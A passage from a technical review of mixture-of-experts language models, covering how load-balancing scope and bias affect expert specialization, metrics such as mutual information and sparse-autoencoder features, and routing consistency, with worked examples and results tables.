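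Weighting each expert by its load gives 0.28 instead. This weighted score is also the accuracy of guessing a token's domain from its expert. Random guessing among four equal domains would give 0.25. The weighted and unweighted scores are equal when the load is exactly even, so the difference matters most at low utilization, where the testbed's narrow-scope runs had their highest purities. Some of the apparent gain from weaker balancing could come from lightly loaded, selective experts rather than better sorting of most tokens. Plotting load-weighted purity against utilization would show how much.

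Falke and colleagues give 1/32 as the minimum for both purity and utilization, which is too low in both cases. As noted earlier, purity can't fall below 1/8 with eight equal domains. Utilization can't fall below 4/32, because even a completely collapsed router sends each token to four of the 32 experts.

The chance baseline for purity could be higher than 1/8 because the score covers only tokens that the classifier recognized with confidence, and some languages may have more of these than others. Shuffling the language labels among the scored tokens would account for this.

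High purity is also easier to reach here than on ordinary text, because the languages mostly use different scripts and a router can learn to separate them from the tokens alone. The testbed works well for checking whether a balancing scheme permits specialization by domain, but it can't show that a router recognizes subjects.

### Capacity limits

The runs described so far dropped no tokens. When Falke and colleagues limited the number of tokens an expert could process on each device, the highest purity fell, and stricter limits lowered it further. The models with the best validation loss were also no longer those with a wide scope and high purity, but those with strong balancing over a narrow scope.

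In the opening example, suppose a device holds only the code sequence and the capacity factor is 1.25. Each of the four experts can then process at most 31.25% of the device's tokens. Experts 1 and 2 together can process 62.5%, so the device drops the other 37.5%, although the load over both sequences is perfectly balanced. A wide-scope loss does not penalize this local imbalance, so a comparison of wide and narrow scopes under a tight capacity limit will tend to favour the narrow scope.

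Falke and colleagues trace the preference for narrow scopes to two requirements that engineers have tended to treat as one. The first is that every expert gets enough tokens over the course of training to prevent dead experts. The second, which is the only one that calls for a narrow scope, is that load is even on every micro-batch so that the cluster can run at full speed.

### Other settings

Each testbed sequence contained only one language, which makes the narrowest scope as restrictive as possible. In ordinary training, engineers often pack several short documents into one sequence. Documents in Dolma3 average 1,650 tokens, so an 8,192-token sequence holds about five. If these came from different domains, a sequence-level loss would allow some specialization, but much less than a loss computed over a batch of dozens or thousands of sequences. Studies of narrow scopes should therefore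 report how they packed their text.

The main pattern also appeared in a setup where the number of experts didn't match the number of domains, with 32 experts and seven languages. Each language needs about 4.6 experts' worth of capacity, so some experts have to mix languages when the load is even. The highest possible purity under exact balance is therefore about 0.95 instead of 1. Raw purities from the two setups are not quite comparable as a result, but each setup can still show the effect of scope.

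As the experts became smaller and more numerous, the model with the lowest validation loss had lower utilization. A comparison at nearly perfect balance therefore may not cover the settings that engineers would choose in practice.

The curves also differed between layers. In an eight-layer model where every other layer had experts, the first expert layer had low purity under every scheme, and its utilization varied widely. The last expert layer had high utilization in every model and higher purity than any single-layer model reached. Averaging over layers could therefore hide the layers where a balancing scheme makes a difference, so each layer needs its own curve.

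### A check in a larger model

Falke and colleagues trained models with 9.6 billion parameters on two trillion tokens of Dolma3, using scopes of 4, 16 and 64 sequences. The models had 128 experts in every other layer and k = 4. All three used the same balancing coefficient and reached a utilization of about 0.96, so in this case the same coefficient allowed a comparison at similar load. Wider scopes gave lower validation loss on every part of the data. The gains were largest on specialized text, such as mathematics and scientific papers, and smaller on general web pages.

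This is good evidence that scope matters at a larger scale, even when total load is about equally balanced. The evidence for specialization is indirect, because purity depends on the testbed's language labels and Falke and colleagues didn't measure it in these models. The larger gains on specialized text are what we would expect if experts had become more specialized, but routing statistics for each domain would test for specialization directly.

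A utilization of 0.96 can also describe different loads. If half of the 128 experts receive 8% more than an equal share and the other half 8% less, MaxVio is only 0.08. But if a single expert takes all the excess, it receives about six times an equal share, and MaxVio is 5.1. Reporting both numbers would rule out a single overloaded expert in either model.

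## Measuring the router with and without its balancing bias

A model trained with bias-based balancing can have two different specialization scores, because the bias is separate from the router's weights. A researcher can count the experts that the running model selects (the deployed reading), or set every bias to zero and count the experts that the router's scores alone would select (the bias-removed reading). A model trained with only a load-balancing loss has one reading, because it has no bias to remove.

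Take a layer with two experts and k = 1. For 100 tokens of code and 100 of law, the table shows how far expert 1's score is above expert 2's:

| Expert 1's lead | Code tokens | Law tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.2 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.05 to 0.2 | 30 | 10 |
| 0 to 0.05 | 10 | 10 |
| Below 0 | 10 | 70 |

With no bias, expert 1 receives 90 code tokens and 30 law tokens, as in the earlier mutual information example, so I(E;D) is 0.205 nats. To balance an equal mix of code and law, the bias needs to favour expert 2 by 0.05. Expert 1 then receives 80 code tokens and 20 law tokens, and I(E;D) is 0.193. But if the training text is all code, the bias needs to favour expert 2 by 0.2 to split the code tokens evenly. Expert 1 then receives 50 code tokens and 10 law tokens, and I(E;D) drops to 0.102, even though the router's weights are the same in all three cases.

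The choice to measure the router with or without its bias matters for many current models. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5.3 and MiMo-V2.6 among those that use the bias, some of them with a weak balancing loss as well.

### The specialization probe

Hou and Yurtsever measured the router with and without its balancing bias in the same models. They started from a released OLMoE checkpoint with 6.9 billion parameters, 16 layers, 64 experts per layer and k = 8, and continued training it on code. In the "cold start" they trained directly on code for 16,500 steps, or about 540 million tokens. In the "warm start" they first trained for the same number of steps on a mixed corpus of web text, instructions, mathematics, scientific papers, Stack Exchange and Wikipedia.

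Hou and Yurtsever compared four methods: no balancing, a load-balancing loss with a weight of 0.01, and two versions of the balancing bias. The fixed-step bias is the original rule from Wang and colleagues. The scaled bias is Hou and Yurtsever's own rule, which moves each expert's bias in proportion to how far that expert's load is from an equal share.

For the probe, they ran each model on 256 held-out passages of 4,096 tokens from each of seven domains (the six in the mixed corpus, plus code). They calculated I(E;D) for each layer and averaged over the 16 layers. The maximum is ln 7, or about 1.95 nats. Shuffling the domain labels between whole passages gave a chance baseline of 0.0007. The bias formula for independent assignments would give about 0.000003, some 200 times less, so shuffling by passage was important. Both figures are far below the released checkpoint's score of 0.141, which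 is only 7% of the maximum.

The marginal routing entropy was within 3% of its maximum in every model, so a low score doesn't mean that the router had collapsed onto a few experts. Collapse would also lower the score, because I(E;D) can't exceed that entropy.

In the table, MaxVio is measured on the mixed domains at the end of the mixed stage, and on code alone at the end of training on code.

| Model | Mixed: MaxVio | Mixed: I(E;D) | Code, cold: MaxVio | Code, cold: I(E;D) | Code, warm: MaxVio | Code, warm: I(E;D) |
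|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released checkpoint | 0.83 | 0.141 | 5.23 | 0.141 | 5.23 | 0.141 |
| No balancing | 0.91 | 0.146 | 5.79 | 0.137 | 5.71 | 0.143 |
| Loss, weight 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.135 | 4.29 | 0.110 | 4.42 | 0.114 |
| Fixed-step bias, deployed | 0.34 | 0.145 | 0.46 | 0.074 | 0.51 | 0.077 |
| Fixed-step bias, removed | 0.87 | 0.147 | 4.14 | 0.110 | 4.61 | 0.125 |
| Scaled bias, deployed | 0.07 | 0.145 | 0.11 | 0.074 | 0.11 | 0.077 |
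| Scaled bias, removed | 0.88 | 0.147 | 4.14 | 0.111 | 4.62 | 0.125 |

On the mixed corpus, both versions of the bias made the load much more even while barely reducing mutual information. The balancing loss did worse on both measures. The gap between its score of 0.135 and 0.145 is larger than the choice of test passages would explain, since the bootstrap intervals were less than 0.006 wide. However, Hou and Yurtsever trained each of these models from a single seed.

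Balancing scope may explain part of the difference on mixed data. The loss responds to one batch of only eight sequences at a time, while the bias accumulates over many batches. Falke and colleagues found that the two methods perform about equally well at the same wide scope.

### Training on a single domain

The bias did much more harm once training moved to code. When all the training text is code, an expert's load is its share of the code tokens, p(e|code). Even load therefore requires each of the 64 experts to receive 1/64 of the code assignments, regardless of which experts suit code best. A wider balancing scope can't help, because every batch contains only code.

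That was a large change for this model. The released checkpoint's MaxVio of 5.23 on code means that the busiest expert in an average layer processed about 78% of code tokens, compared with 12.5% under an equal split. With the fixed-step bias, the busiest expert's share fell to 18%.

Spreading code evenly doesn't force the overall score to be low. If code used all the experts equally but each of the other six domains had eight experts to itself, I(E;D) would still be 1.61 nats. Hou and Yurtsever attribute about half of the fall in the deployed score to code itself and the other half to the other six domains. Each expert has only one bias, which applies to all text, so biases fitted to code also made those domains use the experts more similarly.

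Setting the bias to zero recovered much of the drop in the score. In the cold start, the score was 0.137 without balancing and 0.074 with it. Zeroing the bias raised it to 0.110, recovering 57% of the drop. In the warm start, the recovery was 73%. The rest of the drop came from changes to the model's weights, since the bias also determines which tokens train each expert. These changes were larger in the cold start, where the biases were still at zero when the training text changed.

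The evidence is mixed on whether balancing on a single domain also makes a model worse at its tasks. In *Router Prior Bias*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model, on mathematics with and without a load-balancing loss. With about 94,000 training examples, the average score over nine benchmarks was 31.2 with the loss and 40.4 without it. On a different set of 20,000 examples, the scores were nearly equal, at 20.6 and 20.3.

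### How unequal load reverses the ranking

In the cold start, mutual information was higher with the loss (0.110) than with the bias (0.074). But the model trained with the loss hardly balanced its load on code, and its busiest expert still processed about 66% of code tokens in an average layer. Mutual information alone is therefore not enough to conclude that the loss preserves more specialization.

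Removing the bias is one way to compare the methods at similar load. MaxVio then rises to 4.14, close to the 4.29 for the loss, and mutual information is 0.110 for both. In the warm start, the model trained with the bias has higher mutual information than the one trained with the loss (0.125 against 0.114), but its MaxVio is also slightly higher.

The other way is to strengthen the loss until its load is closer to that of the deployed bias models, which Hou and Yurtsever did with weights of 0.08 and 0.4. Each increase made the load more even and lowered the mutual information, in both the cold and warm starts and on the mixed corpus. At 0.4, the load was still less even than under either version of the bias, and the mutual information was also lower, which reversed the ranking from the original comparison. The loads don't have to match exactly to establish this reversal, because the loss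 did worse on both measures.

Perplexity points the same way. These are the cold-start results, with MaxVio calculated on each training batch and averaged over the last 2,000 steps:

| Method | MaxVio per batch | Perplexity, code | Perplexity, mixed corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, weight 0.01 | 4.43 | 2.19 | 7.21 |
| Loss, weight 0.08 | 2.30 | 2.22 | 7.32 |
| Loss, weight 0.4 | 0.95 | 2.25 | 7.60 |
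| Fixed-step bias | 1.01 | 2.19 | 7.36 |
| Scaled bias | 0.90 | 2.19 | 7.39 |

At a weight of 0.4, the loss balances individual batches about as well as the bias does, but the model trained with the loss predicts both kinds of text worse.

In the probe, however, the same model is less balanced than the bias models. The probe counts about a million tokens of code together, so an overload that moves from one expert to another between batches averages out, while a persistent one doesn't. Hou and Yurtsever found this difference in models they trained from scratch when they recalculated MaxVio from the total load over 2,000 steps. With either version of the bias, the result was less than a quarter of the per-batch figure in all but two layers. With the loss, it was more than 65% of the per-batch figure in every layer. Any claim of equal load therefore has to include the number of tokens counted,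 and a specialization metric needs a load figure from the same text.

### Perplexity with the bias on and off

Hou and Yurtsever also tested whether the experts work better with the router's own choices. They set the biases to zero after training and measured perplexity again:

| Model | Code, bias on | Code, bias off | Mixed, bias on | Mixed, bias off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-step bias, cold | 2.19 | 2.17 | 7.36 | 7.17 |
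| Scaled bias, cold | 2.19 | 2.17 | 7.39 | 7.20 |
| Fixed-step bias, warm | 2.24 | 2.20 | 6.28 | 6.13 |
| Scaled bias, warm | 2.23 | 2.19 | 6.28 | 6.14 |

Perplexity fell in every case, by 0.9% to 2.6%, so the router's preferences were useful as well as more domain-dependent. Hou and Yurtsever don't recommend removing the bias in practice, because most of the original imbalance returns.

The bias models seemed to forget more of the mixed corpus, probably mostly because the bias sent test text to less suitable experts, rather than because the models had lost knowledge. After the cold start, the fixed-step model's perplexity on that corpus was 7.36 with the bias on, compared with 7.23 for the model without balancing. Turning the bias off removes this whole gap. It also removes about 70% of the gap in the warm start, where the model without balancing scored 6.07. Hou and Yurtsever suggest a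 different explanation, that the bias sent code tokens to experts specialized in other domains and overwrote what those experts had learned.

### Limits of the probe

All these models start from one checkpoint, which its developers had trained with a load-balancing loss, so even the model with "no balancing" inherited a router shaped by that loss. The probe therefore measures how each method changes an existing router over a fairly short period of training, not what routers would learn if each method had been in place from the start.

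The experiment also covers only one architecture, with a softmax router, and one abrupt switch to code. At 6.9 billion parameters, the model is much smaller than leading ones. Kim and colleagues' results for a 155-billion-parameter model are consistent with the mixed-data results here, but cover only one balancing scheme.

The labels are another limit, because I(E;D) can't detect experts that specialize in different concepts within code.

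### Choosing a reading

Measuring the router with its bias on shows which experts process each kind of text in the running model. Researchers need this measurement to follow what the model is doing from its expert choices, or to decide which experts to keep in memory for code. Measuring the router with the bias removed helps them study what it has learned and how much of the harm from balancing is in the weights. However, this second measurement describes a model nobody runs, with different load and different outputs. Removing the bias in early layers also changes the inputs to later ones. To avoid this, a researcher could run the model with its bias on and record which experts each layer would have selected without it.

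Removing the bias can lower I(E;D). Suppose expert 1's score exceeds expert 2's by 0.5 for every code token and by 0.3 for every law token. Without a bias, every token goes to expert 1 and I(E;D) is 0. Adding a bias of 0.4 to expert 2's score sends all the code tokens to expert 1 and all the law tokens to expert 2, which raises I(E;D) to its maximum of 0.693. The router's scores already differ between the domains, but without the bias that difference doesn't change which expert is chosen.

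Real routers can develop such shared preferences. Hernanz measures how much the bias has to correct them by its span, the difference between the largest and smallest bias in a layer. In small models with 32 experts, switching the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) from AdamW to Muon raised the average span in the first mixture-of-experts layer from 0.084 to 0.194. Early in training, the router in that layer gave nearly every token the same preferences. The span is worth reporting alongside the readings with and without the bias, because they are identical when it is zero and may differ a lot when it is large.

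When the biases span a very large range, they can outweigh the router's scores, as in the early experiments in *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report*. The experts selected with the biases applied are then weak evidence of what the router has learned.

A researcher could compare routers at equal load by freezing each trained model and fitting new biases on the same mixed text until the load is even. This would also work for models trained with a balancing loss, which have no bias of their own.

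Other kinds of bias need different treatment. In *Overcoming Data Imbalances with Expert Selection Biases*, Tarun, Meister and Bosselut (2026) add a bias that depends on the text's category, such as its language. For each category, they choose a group of experts and add 0.03 to those experts' scores during selection. Keeping this bias on after training usually helps. With the bias on, their model with 10.6 billion parameters had a validation loss on Swahili 0.41% lower than an ordinary model's, compared with 0.30% lower with the bias off.

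However, the deployed reading would then overstate what the router has learned about the categories, because the bias uses the category label. With a large enough bias, even a router that ignored its input would send each category to its own experts and get a high score. Only the bias-removed reading can test whether the router recognizes the categories.

Lee and colleagues follow this principle. They add a bias to steer fine-tuning towards the original model's routing, then remove it before measuring and call the result "bias-free". But their definition mentions only the bias they added, and Moonlight also has a balancing bias from its original training. When a model has more than one bias, researchers need to report which ones were on when they measured specialization.

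## From domain labels to concepts

Experts can be clearly specialized and still score low on every metric that uses domain labels. *SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang et al., 2026) used a language model to describe all 128 experts in one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B and then sort the descriptions into eleven groups. Three of the groups, with 36 experts in total, covered text form (such as punctuation and document structure), language, and names and identifiers rather than subject matter. An expert for punctuation is active on code, law and fiction alike, so it adds little to I(E;D).

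Other studies reached similar conclusions. Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, found experts in six models that specialize in particular parts of speech. Wang and colleagues link their "standing committees", the experts used for every subject, to syntax and the structure of reasoning.

A high domain score doesn't show that experts specialize by concept, either. Even a hash router partly separates Python from English prose. An expert may also have several unrelated specialties. Zhuo and colleagues found one that handles exercise and health as well as algorithms and data structures.

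### Controlling for the token

To find out whether routing follows concepts or only tokens, a researcher can compare occurrences of the same token. If T is the token's identity and C is a concept label, the token-controlled mutual information is

I(E;C|T) = Σ p(t) · I(E;C | T = t), summed over all tokens t

This is how much the selected expert tells about the concept when the token is already known. It also equals H(E|T) − H(E|C,T).

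For example, take the words "return" and "for", which are keywords in Python and ordinary words in English. Suppose a sample contains each word 100 times:

| | Python keyword | Ordinary English |
|---|---|---|
| "return" | 80 | 20 |
| "for" | 20 | 80 |

Consider three routers for a layer with two experts and k = 1:

- The token router sends every "return" to expert 1 and every "for" to expert 2.
- The concept router sends every Python keyword to expert 1 and every ordinary word to expert 2.
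- The mixed router sends "return" as a keyword and "for" as an ordinary word to expert 1, and everything else to expert 2.

| Router | I(E;C), nats | Token-controlled, nats |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 0.193 | 0 |
| Concept | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Mixed | 0 | 0.500 |

Under the token router, 80% of expert 1's tokens are keywords, so the choice of expert gives some information about the concept. All of that information comes from the token, because the router treats both uses of "return" identically. The mixed router separates the two uses of each word perfectly, but each of its experts receives equal numbers of keywords and ordinary words, so I(E;C) is 0.

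The maximum of I(E;C|T) is H(C|T), the uncertainty about the concept that remains once the token is known, which is 0.500 nats here. If each token carries only one concept, the maximum is 0, and the measure can't distinguish an expert for the concept from an expert for the token. The measure therefore covers only ambiguous tokens, and a study that uses it should also report H(C|T).

Controlling for the token also requires far more data, because each token has its own table. With 64 experts, a concept that is either present or absent, and 1,000 ambiguous tokens, the earlier formula gives a bias of up to 1,000 × 63 / (2n), where n is the number of assignments. For a million assignments, that is about 0.03 nats, compared with 0.00003 without the control. A suitable chance baseline shuffles concept labels only among occurrences of the same token and keeps occurrences from the same document together.

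In *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues used a simpler test with the same purpose, comparing how a model routes the same word when it has different meanings.

### How much routing follows the token

The size of the token effect varies a lot between models. Lasy and colleagues predicted which experts a token would use from only a table of that token's past routing. They scored the predictions with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of predicted selections that are correct) with recall (the share of actual selections that were predicted). In a middle layer of OLMoE, the table scored 0.56, compared with 0.74 for a classifier that used features of the token in its context. In a middle layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 32 experts per layer, the scores were 0.30 and 0.73. Uncontrolled concept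 information would therefore be harder to interpret in OLMoE, where the token alone explains much more of the routing.

A strong link between tokens and experts, which some studies treat as a sign of interpretability, is not enough to show that a model is interpretable. A hash router has the highest possible mutual information between tokens and experts, because the token fully determines the expert. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, use normalized mutual information between tokens and experts to measure monosemanticity, meaning that each expert has a single meaning. They trained small four-layer models with 256 experts per layer, using either an ordinary linear router or one that compares each token's vector with a learned "anchor" vector for each expert. Averaged over three seeds, the scores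 were 0.512 for the linear router and 0.515 for the anchor router. These scores measure how strongly the choice of expert depends on the token, which is the confound that I(E;C|T) removes.

They also used three language models to rate how coherent each of 2,041 experts was, based on the ten tokens most over-represented among those routed to it. The judges classed 44–54% of experts as syntactic, 18–37% as semantic and the rest as mixed. Because the judges received only lists of tokens, they could not recognize an expert that responds to a common word in one particular context.

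An automatic measure of coherence barely correlated with the judges' ratings (between −0.05 and −0.14). It averaged the similarity of an expert's 20 top tokens in an embedding space. Two reasonable definitions of a coherent expert can therefore give unrelated rankings on the same models.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

Hand-made labels can only test concepts that a researcher has thought of. Many interpretability researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, which learn a list of features from the model itself. Language models seem to represent more features than their vectors have dimensions by letting the features overlap, which researchers call superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites a vector x as a combination of a few features from a much longer list:

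z = TopK(W_enc · x + b), x̂ = W_dec · z + b′

TopK keeps the largest values and sets the others to zero, and training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible. Each entry of z is one feature. A language model then names each feature based on the passages where that feature is most active.

Lasy and colleagues applied this method to routing. Their autoencoders had 32,768 features for OLMoE, with 32 active per token, and 131,072 for gpt-oss-20b, with 64 or 128 active per token. They defined an expert's margin as its raw score minus the k-th highest raw score among the other experts, so the margin is positive when the router selects the expert. They estimated how much each active feature adds to this margin, and looked for features that add more when the router selects the expert than when it doesn't. They assigned each feature to at most one expert.

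They then took each expert's 20 best features and grouped the features' descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. They argue that if an expert had a single coherent domain, its features should all fall into one cluster. Each expert's features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE, compared with the roughly 16.6 that would be expected from random assignment. One expert in gpt-oss-20b, for example, responds to words for injuries, code and scientific notation, the ends of brand names, and electronic components.

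The result is good evidence against experts with one narrow topic each, but it is less decisive about broader domains. A medical expert could occupy several of the 50 clusters, such as anatomy, diseases and drugs, so a count of 1 is too strict a standard. The count also depends on how finely the researchers divide the features. The baseline of 16.6 assumes clusters of equal size, and unequal sizes would lower it and make the experts look closer to random. Shuffling the actual features among experts would give a better baseline.

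Lasy and colleagues suggest that balancing over a small scope helps cause this mixing, because it splits each subject among many experts. One expert might end up with anatomy from a medical micro-batch and contract law from a legal one.

They did not test this and leave the effect of load-balancing losses to future work. The two finished models they examined differ in much more than balancing. They note that OLMoE's training batches contained four million tokens, but the argument depends on the scope of the balancing loss, which can be much smaller than the batch. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models with narrow and wide scopes and compare the number of clusters per expert. If balancing causes the mixing, a wider scope should reduce it. Much of the mixing would remain under their other explanation, that unrelated features interfere less within one expert.

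### Scoring explanations of experts

A more direct test of whether people can understand an expert is to describe it in words and check whether the description predicts when the router selects it. Lasy and colleagues gave a language model passages in which one of an expert's 45 best features was active, including some where the router had not selected the expert. The model wrote a single description of the expert. A second model then read the description and judged which of 100 new passages matched it. The router had selected the expert for the highlighted tokens in 15 of these passages and for no tokens in the other 85.

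The average F1 was 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE. Predictions from a list of each expert's 100 most frequent tokens scored 0.30 and 0.34. Accepting every passage would score 0.26, so the descriptions contain information but leave out a lot. For one version of the gpt-oss-20b descriptions, precision was 0.47, so the second model was wrong about more than half of the passages it accepted. Its judgments agreed with those of human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

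*The Expert Strikes Back* reports much higher F1 scores, above 0.8 for most experts in selected layers of OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5 and Qwen3-30B-A3B. That test used ten passages where the expert was active and ten where it was not, so accepting every passage would score 0.67. The ratio of positive to negative passages can by itself change F1 substantially. If a description leads the judge to accept 80% of the positive passages and 20% of the negative ones, F1 is 0.80 with equal numbers of each, but only 0.55 with 15 positives and 85 negatives.

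The choice of passages also affects what the score measures. *The Expert Strikes Back* ranked passages by the size of the expert's weighted output, g_i(x) · ‖E_i(x)‖, because an expert can be selected and still contribute very little. It processed about 62,500 passages of 32 tokens and kept the top 40 for each expert, using some to write the description and others to test it. The score therefore shows how well a description fits less than a thousandth of the text.

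Lasy and colleagues ran the same explanation method through their own test, where it scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. On OLMoE it scored lower than the token list, and 19% of the experts scored zero because their descriptions were too narrow. The difference in proportions can't explain the gap between the two methods' scores, since both were measured with the same test. However, the test covers all the tokens an expert receives, which suits a method that lists many features.

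### One task or several

*The Expert Strikes Back* concludes that an expert usually performs one task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, that is narrower than a domain but more abstract than a token. Lasy and colleagues agree that domains are too broad and token lists too shallow to describe an expert, but they disagree that one task is enough.

Some of the evidence for the single-task view comes from sparse probing, which tests whether a simple classifier can recognize a concept from a few neurons. The researchers probed six mixture-of-experts models and six ordinary ones for 58 concepts in grammar, LaTeX, code and the form of words. In the mixture-of-experts models, a classifier using a single neuron often reached a nearly perfect F1 score.

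The comparison probably favours these models somewhat. It uses the best result across all layers and experts, so it chooses from 1,024 experts in OLMoE but only 32 feed-forward networks in the dense OLMo-7B. It also tests each expert only on tokens the router sent to it. If 95% of those tokens carry the concept, answering "yes" every time gives an F1 of 0.97, unless the researchers rebalanced the samples after routing. Some of the concepts, such as whether a token contains a digit, also depend only on the token itself.

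As a second piece of evidence, the researchers compared each expert with the average for its layer. They sorted the vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 clusters. For each expert, they calculated one Jensen–Shannon divergence for the tokens it receives and another for the tokens its output makes more likely, then subtracted the value expected from random sampling.

With 5,000 clusters, OLMoE's LaTeX expert scores only 0.065 for the tokens it receives, because mathematical text contains many different tokens. It scores 0.349 for the tokens it promotes, which are mostly closing brackets. A metric based only on the tokens routed to the expert would therefore miss most of its specialization.

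In late layers, output scores were much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. *The Expert Strikes Back* treats this as strong proof that experts perform narrow tasks, but finer categories tend to raise a divergence whether or not the experts are narrow, just as finer labels raise I(E;D). A more convincing comparison would measure how far the increase exceeds the increase for a baseline, such as a simulated expert for a broad domain.

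The researchers also wrote new sentences from the descriptions of 30 OLMoE experts and checked whether the described expert promoted the expected word. In most cases, that expert was among the top eight contributors. OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so this shows little more than that the router selected the expert. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, but it leaves an average expert out for 87.5% of tokens. The test supports using the descriptions to predict when the router will select an expert, but it doesn't show that the expert has no other tasks.

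One OLMoE expert was labeled as completing common abbreviations because 11 of its 20 example passages contained "i.e.". The label didn't cover the other nine, which showed the expert completing ordinary words, file paths and web addresses. A method that looks for a single theme tends to find the most frequent one and miss the rest.

The two accounts may both be partly right, because they are based on different measurements. An expert could receive many unrelated kinds of token but produce its largest outputs for only one of them. It could also represent injuries and electronic components with separate neurons. Each neuron would then be easy to interpret, but the router would still select the expert for unrelated kinds of token.

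### Contribution and clean representation

Zhuo and colleagues offer a way to measure what experts contribute across many features. They trained autoencoders with about a million features on the output of three layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The layer's output is a weighted sum of the experts' outputs, so an active feature's value splits exactly into one part per expert:

z_i = Σ g_j · (w_i · u_j) + b_i, summed over the selected experts j

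Here g_j is expert j's weight, u_j is its output and w_i is the autoencoder's encoding vector for feature i. If three experts contribute 3, 1 and −2 to a feature, the method ignores the negative contribution and credits the first two with 75% and 25%. An expert "dominates" a feature if it has at least 20% of the credit over the whole sample. In layer 30, 62% of features had exactly one dominant expert.

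The features that an expert dominates often share a theme. For one expert, 86.7% of sampled features concerned Java development, compared with 1.9% of features from other experts. Another had 78.6% on front-end web code, and a third had 78.1% on geometry. These are selected examples, and not every expert has a single theme, as the one for both fitness and algorithms shows. Still, the themes are more coherent than Lasy and colleagues' cluster counts suggest. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer, two to four times as many as the models in that study, so each may need to cover fewer categories. The Java features could also fall into several clusters, such as imports, databases and Android.

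A stricter definition is possible when the features are known in advance. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) call an expert specialized if it meets two conditions. The router must send it inputs where a certain feature is active, and the expert must represent that feature with little overlap with others. They measure how much of a dimension feature i has to itself in an expert:

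D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

W_i is the vector representing feature i, and Ŵ_i is the same vector scaled to length 1. Two features at right angles each score 1, while two that share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions each score 0.5.

In one experiment, toy models with ten experts and k = 1 learned to reconstruct artificial inputs with 100 features. With ordinary random starting weights, 461 of 1,000 experts represented no feature cleanly. Experts that represented exactly one feature handled 9.6% of all inputs on average, close to an equal share of 10%. These experts handled 17.9% of the inputs in which their feature was active, and 67.2% of those in which it was the only active feature. Experts could therefore be specialized while the load stayed nearly even.

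The definition is harder to apply to language models, which usually select several experts per token and whose features nobody knows in advance. The paper is also inconsistent about which of its experiments used a load-balancing loss, so it provides little evidence about how balancing affects specialization.

### Comparing balancing schemes by concept

Zhuo and colleagues suggest using their method to compare load-balancing losses, but they studied only one model. Ternovtsii and Bilak trained models with several versions of the loss, but for that comparison they report only perplexity and the number of dead experts, not their measures of specialization.

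A comparison of this kind first needs the same concepts for every model. If researchers train a separate autoencoder for each model, a difference in score may come from the autoencoders rather than the models. For example, Lasy and colleagues predicted the same routing in layer 16 of gpt-oss-20b with an F1 of 0.30 using an autoencoder with 64 active features per token, and 0.44 using one with 128.

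One solution is to label a fixed set of texts once and use those labels for every model. The labels could come from simple rules, such as those for parts of speech or LaTeX subscripts in *The Expert Strikes Back*, or from the autoencoder of a separate reference model. Each token has many active autoencoder features, so the calculation would treat each feature as a separate yes-or-no label and control for the token. Features from a reference model may suit some of the compared models better than others, so it would be worth repeating the comparison with a second reference model.

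Rare concepts look specialized by default because they have few expert assignments. A concept that occurs ten times in the sample has only 80 when k = 8. With 64 experts, chance alone would produce a KL divergence of roughly 63 / (2 × 80), or 0.39 nats, between the concept's expert use and the overall load. For a concept with 10,000 occurrences, the figure is 0.0004 nats. For a given k, the effect is larger when more of the layer's experts are in use. The dominance measure has a similar weakness, because a feature that is active only once can have at most five dominant experts, even if more would share it in a larger sample.

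Load also affects the dominance measure, which adds up contributions over all tokens. An expert that the router selects more often will tend to get more of the credit for each feature, even if its output for a single token is no larger. Better balancing could therefore change the number of dominant experts per feature without changing what the experts compute.

Explanation scores depend on load in a different way. In Hou and Yurtsever's study, the busiest expert in an average layer processed about 78% of code tokens before balancing. If each expert's share of positive test passages matched its share of tokens, a description that matched every passage would score 0.88 for that expert but 0.22 for one with 12.5% of the tokens. Using 15% positive passages for every expert, as Lasy and colleagues did, removes the busier expert's advantage.

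It doesn't make the negative passages comparable, though, because they come from text where the router never selects the expert, and such text becomes rare and unusual as the expert's load rises. If selections were independent, an expert with 12.5% of tokens would be absent from 1.4% of 32-token passages, and one with 25% from only 0.01%. Using individual tokens as positives and negatives, matched by token identity, would avoid this problem and stop a description from scoring well just by listing words.

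Measured specialization also depends on the stage of training. *Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models*, presented at ICML in 2026, introduces a Semantic Specialization Index that uses autoencoder features. The index rose and fell during training, and it did not keep increasing as models got better at predicting text. According to the paper, this suggests that there is an optimal level of specialization. If so, a higher score does not by itself mean a better balancing scheme. The index could also change in the same way under two schemes but at different speeds, making them appear different at any one checkpoint, so a fair comparison would measure both at several points in training.

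## Routing consistency across contexts

If experts specialize in concepts, the experts a word uses should depend on what it means in context. Researchers often test this by comparing the experts that two tokens use, and they call the result routing "consistency". The term covers three different questions:

- Does the same token go to the same experts in different contexts?
- Do different tokens with the same meaning share experts?
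- Do neighbouring tokens share experts?

A router that follows concepts should have low consistency on the first question when the meaning changes, and high consistency on the second. A router that follows only the token does the reverse, as these examples show:

| Router follows | River "bank" and financial "bank" | Financial "bank" and "lender" | Neighbouring tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Same experts | Unrelated experts | Mostly unrelated experts |
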